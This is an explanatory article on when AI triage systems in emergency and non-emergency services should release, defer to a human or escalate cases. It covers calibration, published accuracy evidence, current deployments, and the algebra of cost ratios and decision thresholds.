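# When should an AI triage system hand a case to a human? Setting deferral thresholds when missed emergencies cost far more than false alarms

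## What does it mean for an AI triage system to defer a case?

Triage means sorting patients or callers by how urgently they need help. Emergency services do this because they rarely have enough ambulances, beds and staff to see everyone at once. An AI triage system does part of this sorting, and it can settle a case itself or pass it to a human. Passing a case to a human is usually called deferral. Deciding when the system should defer is hard because a missed emergency does far more harm than a false alarm, while true emergencies are a small share of all cases and that share changes over time.

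The earliest point of triage is the emergency call. A dispatcher gathers information, judges how serious the situation is, sends an ambulance or other help, and tells the caller what to do in the meantime (Biesheuvel, Dongelmans and Elbers, 2024, *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine*). At the door of the emergency department, staff grade each arrival on a fixed scale, such as the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester Triage System, based on the patient's complaint, vital signs and likely needs. At home, with no professional involved, a person types symptoms into a symptom checker or chatbot and is told to call an ambulance, see a doctor this week or stay in bed.

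Undertriage gives a case a lower urgency than it needs, which delays treatment. Overtriage gives a case a higher urgency than it needs. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a review of the field by Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), describes how overtriage uses up staff and beds and adds to the crowding that hurts other patients.

Deferral is older than AI. On NHS 111, the English telephone line for urgent but not obviously life-threatening problems, a call handler starts the triage and works out whether the caller needs to speak to a clinician. The line received 19.9 million calls in the year to March 2026, and clinicians assessed 45% of the calls that went through triage, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026). The handlers use fixed-rule software, which may overtriage as a precaution when information is limited, according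 to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026). An AI system that defers has the same basic design but uses a statistical model instead of fixed rules.

### From a case to an action

A triage model uses what staff know at first contact, such as the patient's age, complaint, vital signs, earlier hospital visits, and a nurse's typed notes or the transcript of a call. Developers train it on past cases with known outcomes, for instance whether the patient ended up in intensive care. Training adjusts the weight of each piece of information until the model's outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. For a new case, the model outputs a risk score between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the case is an emergency.

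A model's scores depend on which outcome its developers used to define an emergency. Someone with a severe allergic reaction may need adrenaline within minutes and still go home the same day. If the developers defined an emergency as an intensive care admission, that patient counts as a non-emergency in the training data, and the model will learn to score similar patients low.

Two thresholds then turn the score into an action. If the score is below the release threshold, the system releases the case, settling it as a non-emergency without human review. If the score is above the escalation threshold, the system escalates the case, treating it as an emergency without waiting for a human decision, for example by sending an ambulance. It defers all cases in between to a human.

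The table shows 10,000 invented cases, of which 100 are true emergencies, so the base rate (the share of all cases that are true emergencies) is 1%. The release threshold is arbitrarily set at a risk of 0.5% and the escalation threshold, also arbitrary, at 20%.

| Estimated risk | Action | Cases | True emergencies | Non-emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Release | 8,000 | 4 | 7,996 |
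| 0.5% to 5% | Defer | 1,700 | 22 | 1,678 |
| 5% to 20% | Defer | 200 | 24 | 176 |
| Above 20% | Escalate | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All | | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 |

Suppose that every deferred or escalated case counts as an alarm. The system then raises an alarm for 96 of the 100 emergencies, so its sensitivity, the share of emergencies that trigger an alarm, is 96%. It correctly releases 7,996 of the 9,900 non-emergencies, which gives a specificity of 80.8%. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true emergencies, is 96 out of 2,000, or 4.8%. Staff who work behind this system will therefore find about one emergency in every 21 alarms, even though its sensitivity and specificity are both fairly high. This happens because non-emergencies outnumber emergencies by 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones.

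The review rate, the share of all cases that a human must look at, is 19%. It excludes the 100 escalated cases, which do not wait for human review. The system itself undertriages 4 cases (emergencies it released) and overtriages 50 (non-emergencies it escalated). The outcome of the 1,900 deferred cases depends on the human reviewer. A reviewer who misjudged one in ten of the 46 emergencies among them would miss four or five, about as many as the system released.

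Percentages can make a system look safer than it is. Of the 8,000 released cases, 99.95% were non-emergencies, but the other 4 were 4% of all emergencies. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because a system that released every case would be right 99% of the time and miss all 100 emergencies. Whether 4 misses are acceptable in exchange for sparing staff 8,000 cases depends on the cost ratio, which is the harm of one missed emergency divided by the harm of one false alarm.

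### Ranking cases and estimating risk

A threshold of 0.5% makes sense only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its risk scores agree with the observed frequency of emergencies. For example, about 5% of the cases that a calibrated model scores at 5% are emergencies.

Most published results instead measure how well a model ranks cases. The standard measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen emergency has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The invented model in the table has an AUC of about 0.95.

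If all the system's scores are divided by ten, the order of the cases does not change, so the AUC is still 0.95. But a case with a true risk of 4% now scores 0.4% and falls below the release threshold. The system releases 9,700 cases instead of 8,000 and misses 26 emergencies instead of 4. It also escalates no cases, since no score can exceed 10%. An evaluation that reported only the AUC would show no difference between the two systems.

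A model can also be well calibrated but rank cases poorly. A model that gave all 10,000 cases a score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated, because 1% of them are emergencies. But it would be useless, because every case would fall between the thresholds and go to a human. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, because a hospital with enough labelled local cases can rescale the scores. Rescaling that keeps the cases in the same order can't improve the ranking.

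### The evidence on accuracy

The published evidence is strongest for ranking, but it is still thin. Ashour and colleagues searched for comparative studies published from 2010 to 2025 and included 27. Only four, all on adults in emergency departments, were similar enough to pool for the most important outcome, critical illness or deterioration. The pooled AUC was 0.874, with a 95% prediction interval (the range in which a model's AUC would be expected to fall in a new setting) of 0.803 to 0.922. Conventional triage had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.797 in the same four studies, so the models ranked patients better than the existing scales. However, all four studies date from 2018 to 2021 and do not cover the language models that services are now buying.

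An AUC of 0.874 is not enough information to set a threshold, because two models with the same AUC can behave very differently at the low scores where cases are released. But it does allow a rough calculation. If the scores of emergencies and non-emergencies follow two bell curves of equal width, a model with this AUC must raise an alarm for about 55% of non-emergencies to catch 96% of emergencies. For the 10,000 invented cases, that means about 5,600 alarms, compared with 2,000 in the table, so the table is optimistic.

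Sensitivity and specificity measured at actual thresholds would be better than a guess based on a bell curve, but most of the studies did not report both at a stated threshold, which is why Ashour and colleagues pooled AUCs. The studies also reported calibration too inconsistently for it to be pooled. Ashour and colleagues graded the methods of 14 prediction-model studies and rated one at low risk of bias, six at high risk and seven unclear, mostly because of how the researchers had analysed and validated their models.

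For the few studies with usable threshold data, the reviewers projected that AI-assisted triage would lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency department visits. If the low ends of those ranges go together, and the high ends do too, there would be three or four extra false alarms for each avoided miss, which almost anyone would accept. But the projection rests partly on assumed base rates, and the reviewers present it as an illustration, not an observed benefit.

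Symptom checkers perform differently. In studies that reported performance at a threshold, Ashour and colleagues found sensitivity above 90% for urgent conditions but lower specificity, which is the pattern expected of a tool that sends people to hospital when a case is unclear. Shaw and colleagues cite accuracy figures from about 48% to 90%. These findings are compatible because accuracy measures count cautious advice as an error when the patient turns out to be fine.

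### Where systems act without human review in 2026

Emergency services have mostly limited AI agents to non-emergency lines. In Ontario, a voice assistant now answers the non-emergency line of Peel Regional Police, which takes about 300,000 calls a year. It gives information, points callers to online reporting or transfers them. According to Peel Regional Police's *Peel Police Introduce AI Tool to Improve Non-Emergency Call Handling* (2026), the assistant transfers a call to a live operator immediately if it detects an emergency, cannot help or does not understand, and callers can ask for a human at any time.

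Similar systems are spreading quickly in the United States. *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (CBS News, 2026) reports that an AI call taker in Lake County, Indiana, handled more than 35,000 calls within months. In San Diego County, officials credit the sheriff's chatbot with diverting nearly 20% of non-emergency traffic from dispatchers, according to *San Diego Sheriff Taps AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (Government Technology, 2026). The dispatch centre for Salt Lake County, which receives about 600,000 non-emergency calls a year, scheduled its own agent to start on 4 December 2026. The centre's director says in *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* (KSL, 2026) that the agent is "set very sensitive" to anything that sounds like an emergency.

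The police assistant in Sparks, Nevada, comes closest to the three actions. It answers what it can, transfers other callers to the right person or department, and routes possibly life-threatening calls to a 911 dispatcher, according to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls* (2026). But the dispatcher still decides what to send, so this is a fast deferral, not an escalation in the strict sense. The same holds in Peel and Salt Lake County. Release is the only one of the three actions these agents take alone. When suppliers write that an agent "escalates" a call, they generally mean that it passes the call to a human.

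Britain is automating release on a larger scale, for calls to the police non-emergency number, 101. The number receives 20 million calls a year, about four million of them meant for other bodies such as local councils. A new system matches the caller's reason to a list and redirects non-police matters before the caller joins the queue. The UK government's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* (2026) reports pilots in 15 forces and describes two safeguards. Callers hear the system's interpretation of their request and must accept or reject it, and if there is any doubt, the call goes straight to the police.

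Tyler (2026) reports in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* that the city's AI agent answers emergency calls only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already on record. The agent asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash, and any answer but "yes" returns the caller to the human queue. Callers who say yes are told that responders know about the crash, and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have something to add. The city has chosen a situation in which most calls are duplicates, and it lets the caller decide whether to stay on the line instead of using a risk score. AI has a weaker role in Seattle, where it prompts fire dispatchers to send some 911 callers to a nurse line, but the dispatcher still makes the transfer. The city council is scrutinising this arrangement, according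 to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026).

Health services have moved more slowly. Shaw and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that final decisions in the NHS's AI-enabled triage remain subject to human review and that fully automated triage is not widespread. That may change, as NHS England has promised an AI triage tool to all users of the NHS App by April 2028 (*NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, 2026). The tool will either direct patients to a service, which can mean self-care advice, or give clinicians the information to prioritise them. The NHS has written that triage in the app "will include clinical review", but has not made clear whether a clinician will see every case.

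The published hand-over rules state intentions, such as "any doubt" and "very sensitive", but neither the British government nor Peel's police give the level of risk at which a call is handed over or the share of emergencies that the rule misses. Much of the doubt in question is also about what the caller said. A system can understand a caller perfectly and still choose the wrong category without registering any doubt. Motorola Solutions' *Non-Emergency Call Agent* (2026), a fact sheet from a large supplier, lists triggers that guard against some of this. The agent checks every utterance for signs of an emergency, and repeat calls, long silences and long calls also activate a safety net. The repeat-call trigger is sensible because a second call is one of the few signs that a case was wrongly released.

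Serious cases reach these channels. Salesforce, which supplies the software behind the British police chatbot Bobbi, reports that Bobbi has identified at least one high-harm offence every day since its launch and passed it to a human operator. This figure excludes any offences Bobbi missed.

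## How much worse is a missed emergency than a false alarm?

Researchers have often counted triage errors but have rarely measured how much harm each kind does, so the ratio between those harms is partly a matter of judgement. The error counts still help, because they show how many false alarms emergency services already tolerate and how many emergencies human staff miss.

### How often human triage errs

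The largest count of triage errors comes from *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which covers 5.3 million adult visits to the 21 emergency departments of one California health system between 2016 and 2020. Triage nurses had graded each patient from I (most urgent) to V. Five emergency physicians and three nurses wrote rules for checking each grade against the treatment in the patient's electronic record. By these rules, the triage nurses misgraded 32.2% of visits, with 28.9% of all visits graded too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough.

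Nurses gave grade I or II to only 65.9% of the patients who went on to need a critical intervention. The other third received a middle or low grade, including stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs (grade IV) and patients in septic shock who needed a breathing tube (grade III). Critically ill patients are so rare that these misses add little to the 3.3%, which is a share of all visits. Most of the 3.3% were fairly trivial cases, such as a grade V patient who turned out to need one X-ray. Sax and colleagues classed only about a third of the undertriage as meaningful. They judged the nurses' grades with hindsight, and the scale has since moved to a fifth version that the study does not cover.

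Dispatchers have a harder job because they cannot see the patient. *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* (Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues, 2023) compared Finnish dispatchers' priorities with what ambulance crews found on the scene in 6,416 dispatches around Tampere in August 2021. Dispatchers sent ambulances with lights and sirens to 2,341 patients, of whom 688 (29%) were urgent by the crews' criteria. Of the 4,075 patients who got a slower response, 126 were urgent.

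Salminen and colleagues report this as 3% undertriage and 71% overtriage. The same errors give very different rates with other denominators.

| Errors as a share of | Undertriage (126 cases) | Overtriage (1,653 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,416 dispatches | 2.0% | 25.8% |
| Dispatches given that priority (4,075 non-urgent, 2,341 urgent) | 3.1% | 70.6% |
| Patients with that true urgency (814 urgent, 5,602 non-urgent) | 15.5% | 29.5% |

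The Californian 3.3% belongs in the first row, so it isn't comparable with the Finnish 3%. The third row matters most for safety because it gives the chance that the service misses a person with a real emergency. The 15.5% may be an underestimate, because the study included only patients whom an ambulance crew met, so it excluded emergencies among callers who got no ambulance.

*Machine learning models predicting undertriage in telephone triage* (Inokuchi, Iwagami and colleagues, 2022) cites published undertriage rates for telephone triage of 0.04% to 10%, taken from an earlier review and a trial. Differing definitions probably explain much of this 250-fold spread. The paper's own data come from a Japanese house-call service, where nurses had judged 15,442 adults fit to wait for a visiting doctor. The doctors decided that 298 of them (1.9%) needed an ambulance. That figure excludes everyone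 for whom the nurses had called an ambulance straight away.

### The targets for trauma triage

Trauma care is one field that has quantified acceptable error. The American College of Surgeons, which verifies US trauma centres, used to set an "optimal goal of less than 5 percent undertriage", as quoted by Iowa's health department (Iowa HHS). In 2006, the College also recorded general agreement that an overtriage rate of 25% to 50% was acceptable to keep undertriage low.

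Those numbers are no longer official requirements. The current edition of the American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022, revised July 2025) requires centres to audit the "over and under triage rates" of their protocols for calling out the trauma team, but the standard containing this requirement sets no target for either rate. The College's *VRC 2022 Standards Q&As* includes a question about whether the old undertriage requirements still apply, and answers that centres should use only the 2022 edition and flag both kinds of error for review.

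The Washington State Department of Health calculates the rate by dividing the number of patients who met the criteria for a trauma team but did not get one by the total number who met the criteria. A 5% limit on that rate allows far fewer missed patients than a limit of 5% of all arrivals.

American practice fell far short of the old goal. In 2010, 34% of major trauma patients were treated outside the top two levels of trauma centre, according to Nationwide Children's Hospital's *New Study Finds 34% of Severely Injured Patients Undertriaged* (2014). The paper itself, *Undertriage of major trauma patients in the US emergency departments* (2014), estimated that centres at those two levels would need 51.5% more capacity to take every patient who should have gone to them, and concluded that this was not feasible.

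### Reading a ratio from the false alarms a service accepts

A limit on missed emergencies does not set a cost ratio, because it leaves out how many false alarms are needed to meet it. The invented system in the previous section missed 4% of emergencies and raised 1,904 false alarms. A model with the pooled AUC of 0.874 would raise about 5,500 false alarms to miss the same 4%. Both meet a 5% limit. Two people could accept that limit but disagree about whether the second system was worth running, if one thought a miss was 20 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thought it was 500 times as bad.

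Dividing the number of false alarms by the number of misses doesn't show how much worse a miss is either. The Finnish dispatchers made 13 false alarms for every miss, but that ratio would change if they judged calls better or emergencies became rarer, even if nobody's view of the harms changed.

The number of extra false alarms a service accepts to catch one extra emergency indicates how much worse it considers a missed emergency than a false alarm. The Finnish data allow a rough estimate of this number because the dispatchers use four priorities. A and B get lights and sirens, C gets an ambulance within 30 minutes, and D gets one within two hours.

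- Priority B contained 500 urgent patients and 1,500 who were not. Moving B to the slower response would have avoided three false alarms for each emergency it delayed. The service uses sirens anyway, so it behaves as if delaying an emergency is at least three times as bad as a needless siren run.
- Priority C contained 99 urgent patients and 2,161 who were not. Upgrading C would have cost about 22 false alarms for each extra emergency caught. The service doesn't do this, which implies a ratio below 22.

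So the Tampere service acts as if the ratio is between 3 and 22, whether or not anyone there chose it. That range applies to a fairly mild miss, since the patient still gets an ambulance within half an hour or, less often, two hours. A caller whom an AI system releases may get no ambulance at all. A false alarm that only sends the case to a nurse also does less harm than one that sends an ambulance through red lights. Both differences raise the ratio for release. A triage system therefore needs at least two cost ratios, one for choosing between release and deferral and another for choosing between deferral and escalation.

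The same reading applies to a change of system. In the scenario by Ashour and colleagues, the change brings 12 to 38 fewer misses and 45 to 120 more false alarms. Matching the low ends and the high ends of these ranges gave three or four extra false alarms per avoided miss. But Ashour and colleagues do not say that the ends belong together, so the ratio could be as low as 1.2 (45 false alarms for 38 avoided misses) or as high as 10 (120 for 12).

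Ashour and colleagues value the change by multiplying the difference in each type of error by that error's weight and adding the results. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the worst pairing gives −12 × 20 + 120 = −120, a net gain equal to avoiding 120 false alarms. If a miss is only as bad as five, the result is −12 × 5 + 120 = +60, a net loss. The break-even ratio is 10 false alarms per miss, and a hospital still has to decide whether the true ratio is higher or lower.

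The break-even point also depends on how common critical illness is. When a study did not report this rate, Ashour and colleagues typically assumed that 5% to 10% of patients were critically ill. The Californian departments admitted only 1.3% of patients to intensive care, a narrower category that still gives an idea of how low the rate can be. If critical illness were a quarter as common as assumed, the same gain in sensitivity would catch a quarter as many extra patients for about the same number of false alarms. In the worst case, the number of false alarms per extra patient caught would rise from 10 to about 40.

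Researchers can also set a ratio without meaning to. Inokuchi and colleagues trained models to spot undertriaged callers and chose the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, a common convention known as the Youden index. This gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. But 1% of the 298 undertriaged callers is about three people, while 1% of the remaining 15,144 is about 151, so one miss counts as much as about 50 false alarms. If undertriage had been twice as common, the implied ratio would have been about 25, even though each miss would have done the same harm.

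### How high should it be?

The argument for a high ratio is that a miss can do irreversible harm, while a false alarm is over once the ambulance is free again. A stroke patient whom a nurse grades as IV loses brain tissue while waiting and may lose the chance of treatment. Salminen and colleagues accept some overtriage because fast, correct dispatch is crucial in cardiac arrest and stroke. If even one miss in 20 leads to a death and a false alarm takes ten minutes of a nurse's time, a ratio in the hundreds or thousands is easy to defend.

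The argument for a lower ratio starts with the other patients a nurse or ambulance could have been helping. Salminen and colleagues list the harms of heavy overtriage as wasted money, misused resources, ambulance crashes and exhausted crews, and they warn that a crew on a needless urgent run can't answer the next critical call. In the month of the study, dispatchers in the Tampere area, which had 38 advanced-care ambulance units, ordered about 53 needless siren runs a day, compared with 22 that were needed. For emergency departments, Sax and colleagues cite research linking long waits to higher mortality. That research supports both sides, because patients whose emergencies are missed wait longer, and false alarms make other patients wait longer too.

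A little algebra makes the conflict clearer. Set the harm of a miss at 1. Let *f* be the direct harm of a false alarm, and *q* the chance that it delays some other emergency as badly as a miss would. Then

cost ratio = 1 / (*f* + *q*)

Suppose that *f* is 0.002. On a quiet night, *q* is close to zero and the ratio is about 500. If one false alarm in 50 holds up another real emergency, the ratio drops to about 45, and if one in ten does, it drops to about 10. Whatever the value of *f*, the ratio can't exceed 1/*q*. These values are invented, and neither Salminen and colleagues nor Sax and colleagues estimate *q*.

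According to queueing theory, delays grow much faster than load. In the simplest model, with one server and random arrivals, the average wait is one service time when the server is busy half the time, nine service times when it is busy 90% of the time, and 19 at 95%. In the scenario by Ashour and colleagues, workload is instead assumed to rise in proportion to the number of errors, which understates the harm of false alarms in a department that is nearly full.

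Deferring a case to a nurse can still justify a high ratio on a busy evening, as long as the nurses aren't overwhelmed, because a two-minute check delays other care far less than an ambulance run does. But a ratio quoted without the load is hard to interpret.

### Is every false alarm a mistake?

A dispute in 2025 was about what should count as overtriage. Nicoletta and colleagues had assessed the Medical Priority Dispatch System, a widely used set of scripted questions and codes, in Quebec City, and counted three of its priority levels as urgent. The organisation that maintains the system objected in a letter by Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*.

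Their main example is chest pain in a caller aged 35 or over. If the caller has no other symptoms, the system's generic response is one advanced ambulance without sirens. If the caller is also clammy or has a history of heart attacks, the code moves up a level and sirens are accepted practice. The crew may well find a stable patient in either case. Scott and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the dispatch wrong, because the dispatcher had to act on the risk as it appeared over the phone.

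They are right about that. If one such caller in 20 is having a heart attack, sending an ambulance to all 20 may be the correct policy, even though 19 of the runs will look like overtriage afterwards. The Finnish figures also support their complaint about lumping levels together, since 55% of priority A patients were urgent, compared with 25% in priority B. But their letter contains no new data, and they are defending their own product.

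The cost ratio, though, doesn't depend on whether the dispatcher was at fault. The 19 ambulances were unavailable for a while, even if it was sensible to send them. Hindsight counts like those from Tampere are therefore a reasonable way to estimate load, although they are a poor measure of how well dispatchers did their job.

Scott and colleagues also propose that Quebec City use more than its five types of response. With more types to choose from, each false alarm would do less harm, even if predictions did not improve. In Tampere, an obvious place to add a response is the "unspecific symptoms" category, which has no non-urgent option. The Finnish system uses this category when the caller is not with the patient or the dispatcher cannot reach the patient. Crews found that 66 of the 75 patients in this category were not urgent.

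### Weighting each error by its harm

A single ratio treats all missed emergencies as equally bad, but some are worse than others. In *Reducing Emergency Diagnostic Uncertainty with TRACE*, Samadian, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to build these differences into the model. TRACE finds the past patients whose vital signs and complaints most closely match a new patient's. It then multiplies each outcome's harm score by how often that outcome occurred among the matches, and adds up the results. If a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) has a harm score of 100 and a strained muscle has a score of 1, a 2% chance of the clot adds 2 to the total, while a 60% chance of the strain adds only 0.6.

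This is the right way to set up the problem, but the input numbers are weak. TRACE scores the seriousness of a diagnosis by running language software over the wording of its code, without using any data on what happened to patients whose diagnosis was missed. Samadian and colleagues describe the scores as only an approximate guide to severity.

In the test of the triage module, adding the expected-value scores raised one model's accuracy from 60.5% to 70.5% in a sample of 2,501 visits to a single hospital. Accuracy here meant agreement with the triage grade that staff had recorded. If recorded grades are wrong as often as Sax and colleagues found, a model can score well by reproducing the nurses' mistakes, including the missed strokes. TRACE offers a way to use harm estimates once they are available.

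### Who should set the ratio?

Scott and colleagues want each dispatch agency to decide what to send for each code based on its own resources. Finland already does this in part. It has a national system of questions and priorities, and each hospital district enters its own ambulance response into it. Local control makes sense because the ratio depends on load, and the local service knows its load best.

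But local services also have their own interests in the answer, and these have little to do with what is best for patients overall. False alarms use up their budgets and staff time, while the patient bears most of the harm of a miss. Misses are also harder to see, because a caller who is told to stay in bed and dies at home may never appear in the triage statistics, whereas every wasted ambulance run is recorded. Fear of a scandal can push services the other way, towards sending an ambulance to everyone.

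Local discretion also produces uneven results. Undertriage rates differed threefold among the Californian hospitals, even though they belonged to one health system and used the same scale. Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients after adjustment for other characteristics. A ratio that looks reasonable for the average patient can hide a higher rate of missed emergencies in some groups.

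Leaving the ratio to the supplier is worse, because it then becomes a default setting in a product or, with a language model, an implicit result of training that no health service chose. The American College of Surgeons has the expertise to set a national ratio for trauma, but its current triage standard doesn't include one.

Clinicians and researchers should estimate how long a miss delays care, how often that delay matters, and how often a false alarm delays someone else. Sax and colleagues note that this work is still missing, and that services need it to decide how much undertriage and overtriage to accept. Weighing one likely death against longer waits for many people is a value judgement, so the most defensible arrangement is to leave that decision to a publicly accountable body, such as a health ministry or an ambulance authority. That body should publish a range for how many times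 worse a miss is than a false alarm, and let local services move within it as load changes. Anyone with a month of dispatch records could then check whether a service was keeping to the range, using the same calculation that gives 3 to 22 for Tampere.

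## At what level of risk should the system hand over?

Once a service has decided how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, it can calculate the level of risk at which its system should act. The calculation is simplest when there is no human reviewer and the system must either release a case or treat it as an emergency.

### Two actions

Let *p* be the risk that the case is an emergency, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Releasing the case costs *M* if it turns out to be an emergency and nothing otherwise, so the average cost is *pM*. Treating it as an emergency costs *F* if it turns out not to be one, so the average cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. The second cost is lower than the first when

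*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should hand over a case when the risk of an emergency reaches 1/11, or about 9.1%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, just under 1%. The threshold depends only on this ratio. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to emergency triage.

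A caught emergency counts as zero harm in this calculation, although the patient may still come to harm, because *M* is the extra harm of missing an emergency instead of catching it. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) spell out these differences in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*. They also rearrange the rule to show that, at risk *p*, acting makes sense only if a miss is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as a false alarm. At a risk of 20%, that is four times. The range of 3 to 22 for the Finnish dispatchers comes from the same formula, since 25% of their priority B patients and 4.4% of their priority C patients were urgent.

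The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described this rule for medical treatment in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. They called the break-even risk the therapeutic threshold.

### Three actions

A doctor who is unsure can also order a test. Pauker and Kassirer added this option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), and it replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test and act on the result in between. A triage system that defers cases has the same structure, with a human reviewer in place of the test.

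Below a certain risk of pulmonary embolism, even a blood test does more harm than good, because a positive result commits the patient to a CT scan. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, a trial protocol, reports that researchers used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate this threshold as 1.8% in emergency departments. Kline and colleagues wrote an eight-item checklist to identify patients who can skip the test, and found that 1.4% of the low-risk patients who passed it had an embolism. The confidence interval ran from 0.5% to 3%, so the true rate could be above the threshold. Human review of a low-risk call can do harm in the same way, by leading to an unnecessary ambulance run.

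For a triage system, let *d* be the cost of a review, which is mostly staff time. The reviewer misses a share *m* of the emergencies and raises a false alarm for a share *f* of the non-emergencies. The average costs are then:

- Release: *pM*
- Escalate: (1 − *p*)*F*
- Defer: *d* + *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fF*

Deferring costs less than releasing when *d* + *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fF* < *pM*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives

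release threshold = (*d* + *fF*) / (*M*(1 − *m*) + *fF*)

Escalating costs less than deferring when (1 − *p*)*F* < *d* + *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fF*, which gives

escalation threshold = (*F*(1 − *f*) − *d*) / (*F*(1 − *f*) + *mM*)

If reviews are free (*d* = 0), these are the formulas that *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives for a tuberculosis test.

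Suppose that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm (*M* = 100, *F* = 1) and a review is a tenth as bad (*d* = 0.1). Suppose also that the reviewer misses one emergency in ten (*m* = 0.1) and raises a false alarm for one non-emergency in five (*f* = 0.2). The release threshold is then 0.3/90.2, or about 0.33%, and the escalation threshold is 0.7/10.8, or about 6.5%. The table shows how bad each action is on average at four levels of risk, in units of one false alarm.

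| Risk | Release | Defer | Escalate | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.31 | 1.00 | Release |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.99 | Defer |
| 5% | 5.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 | Defer |
| 20% | 20.00 | 2.26 | 0.80 | Escalate |

Review is most useful near 1%, the two-action threshold, where releasing and escalating are about equally bad.

Each threshold comes from applying the two-action rule with its own cost ratio. Deferring a non-emergency instead of releasing it wastes 0.3, while deferring an emergency saves 89.9, so the ratio for release is about 300. Escalating a non-emergency instead of deferring it wastes another 0.7, while escalating an emergency saves 10.1, so the ratio for escalation is about 14.

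### How the inputs move the thresholds

Each row below changes one input and keeps the others at their values in the worked example.

| Change | Release threshold | Escalation threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 6.5% |
| Miss costs 10 (*M* = 10) | 3.3% | 39% |
| Miss costs 1,000 (*M* = 1,000) | 0.033% | 0.69% |
| False alarm costs twice as much (*F* = 2) | 0.55% | 13% |
| Review costs half a false alarm (*d* = 0.5) | 0.78% | 2.8% |
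| Reviewer misses 1% of emergencies (*m* = 0.01) | 0.30% | 39% |
| Reviewer misses 34% of emergencies (*m* = 0.34) | 0.45% | 2.0% |
| Reviewer's false-alarm rate is 5% (*f* = 0.05) | 0.17% | 7.8% |
| Reviewer's false-alarm rate is 50% (*f* = 0.5) | 0.66% | 3.8% |

The reviewer's miss rate hardly affects the release threshold, because even a mediocre reviewer catches more emergencies than no reviewer. But it greatly affects the escalation threshold. The Californian triage nurses gave a middle or low grade to 34% of critically ill patients, which is the 34% in the table. If reviewers missed that share of emergencies, the system should escalate at a risk of 2%.

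A higher review cost pushes the two thresholds towards each other until the deferral band disappears. They can only meet at *F*/(*F* + *M*), where releasing and escalating cost the same. Deferring is cheaper than both at that point if

*d* < (1 − *m* − *f*) × *MF* / (*F* + *M*)

In the worked example, the right-hand side is 0.69, so the system should never defer if a review costs more than about 70% of a false alarm. When *M* is much larger than *F*, this limit barely depends on *M*, because *MF*/(*F* + *M*) is close to *F*. Even if a miss is a million times worse than a false alarm, a review still has to cost less than a false alarm, because the system can escalate the case instead. A two-minute check by a nurse easily meets this condition if a false alarm means sending an ambulance. A half-hour consultation with a doctor may not if a false alarm only means an unneeded clinic appointment.

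The option to escalate greatly affects this limit. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar limit for software that reads documents and can either accept a value or send it to a person. Review there can be worth almost as much as the loss from an undetected error, because the software, unlike a triage system, has no other safe choice.

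The reviewer's accuracy also matters. If the reviewer guesses at random, the term 1 − *m* − *f* is zero, so the review is worthless even if it is free. In the worked example, with *d* = 0.1, the band disappears once the reviewer misses about 70% of emergencies.

When staff are busy, *d* should also include the delay each review causes to other cases. *Queue & AI* (2026) treats this delay as a separate congestion cost.

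### Why high-risk cases should not wait

The system should escalate the most worrying cases directly, even though sending them to a human seems cautious. At a risk of 20%, the expected loss is 2.26 from deferring and 0.80 from escalating, and most of the 2.26 is harm to patients whose emergencies the reviewer misses. A reviewer who is right nine times out of ten is a good safeguard for a case that the system would otherwise release. If the case would otherwise get an ambulance, review adds a chance of missing an emergency.

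The invented system with 10,000 cases had an escalation threshold of 20%, so it deferred 200 cases with a risk between 5% and 20%, of which 24 were emergencies. At the costs in the worked example, escalating all 200 would cost 176 in false alarms. Deferring them costs about 295, including 240 for the two or three emergencies the reviewer would be expected to miss, so the 20% threshold was much too high.

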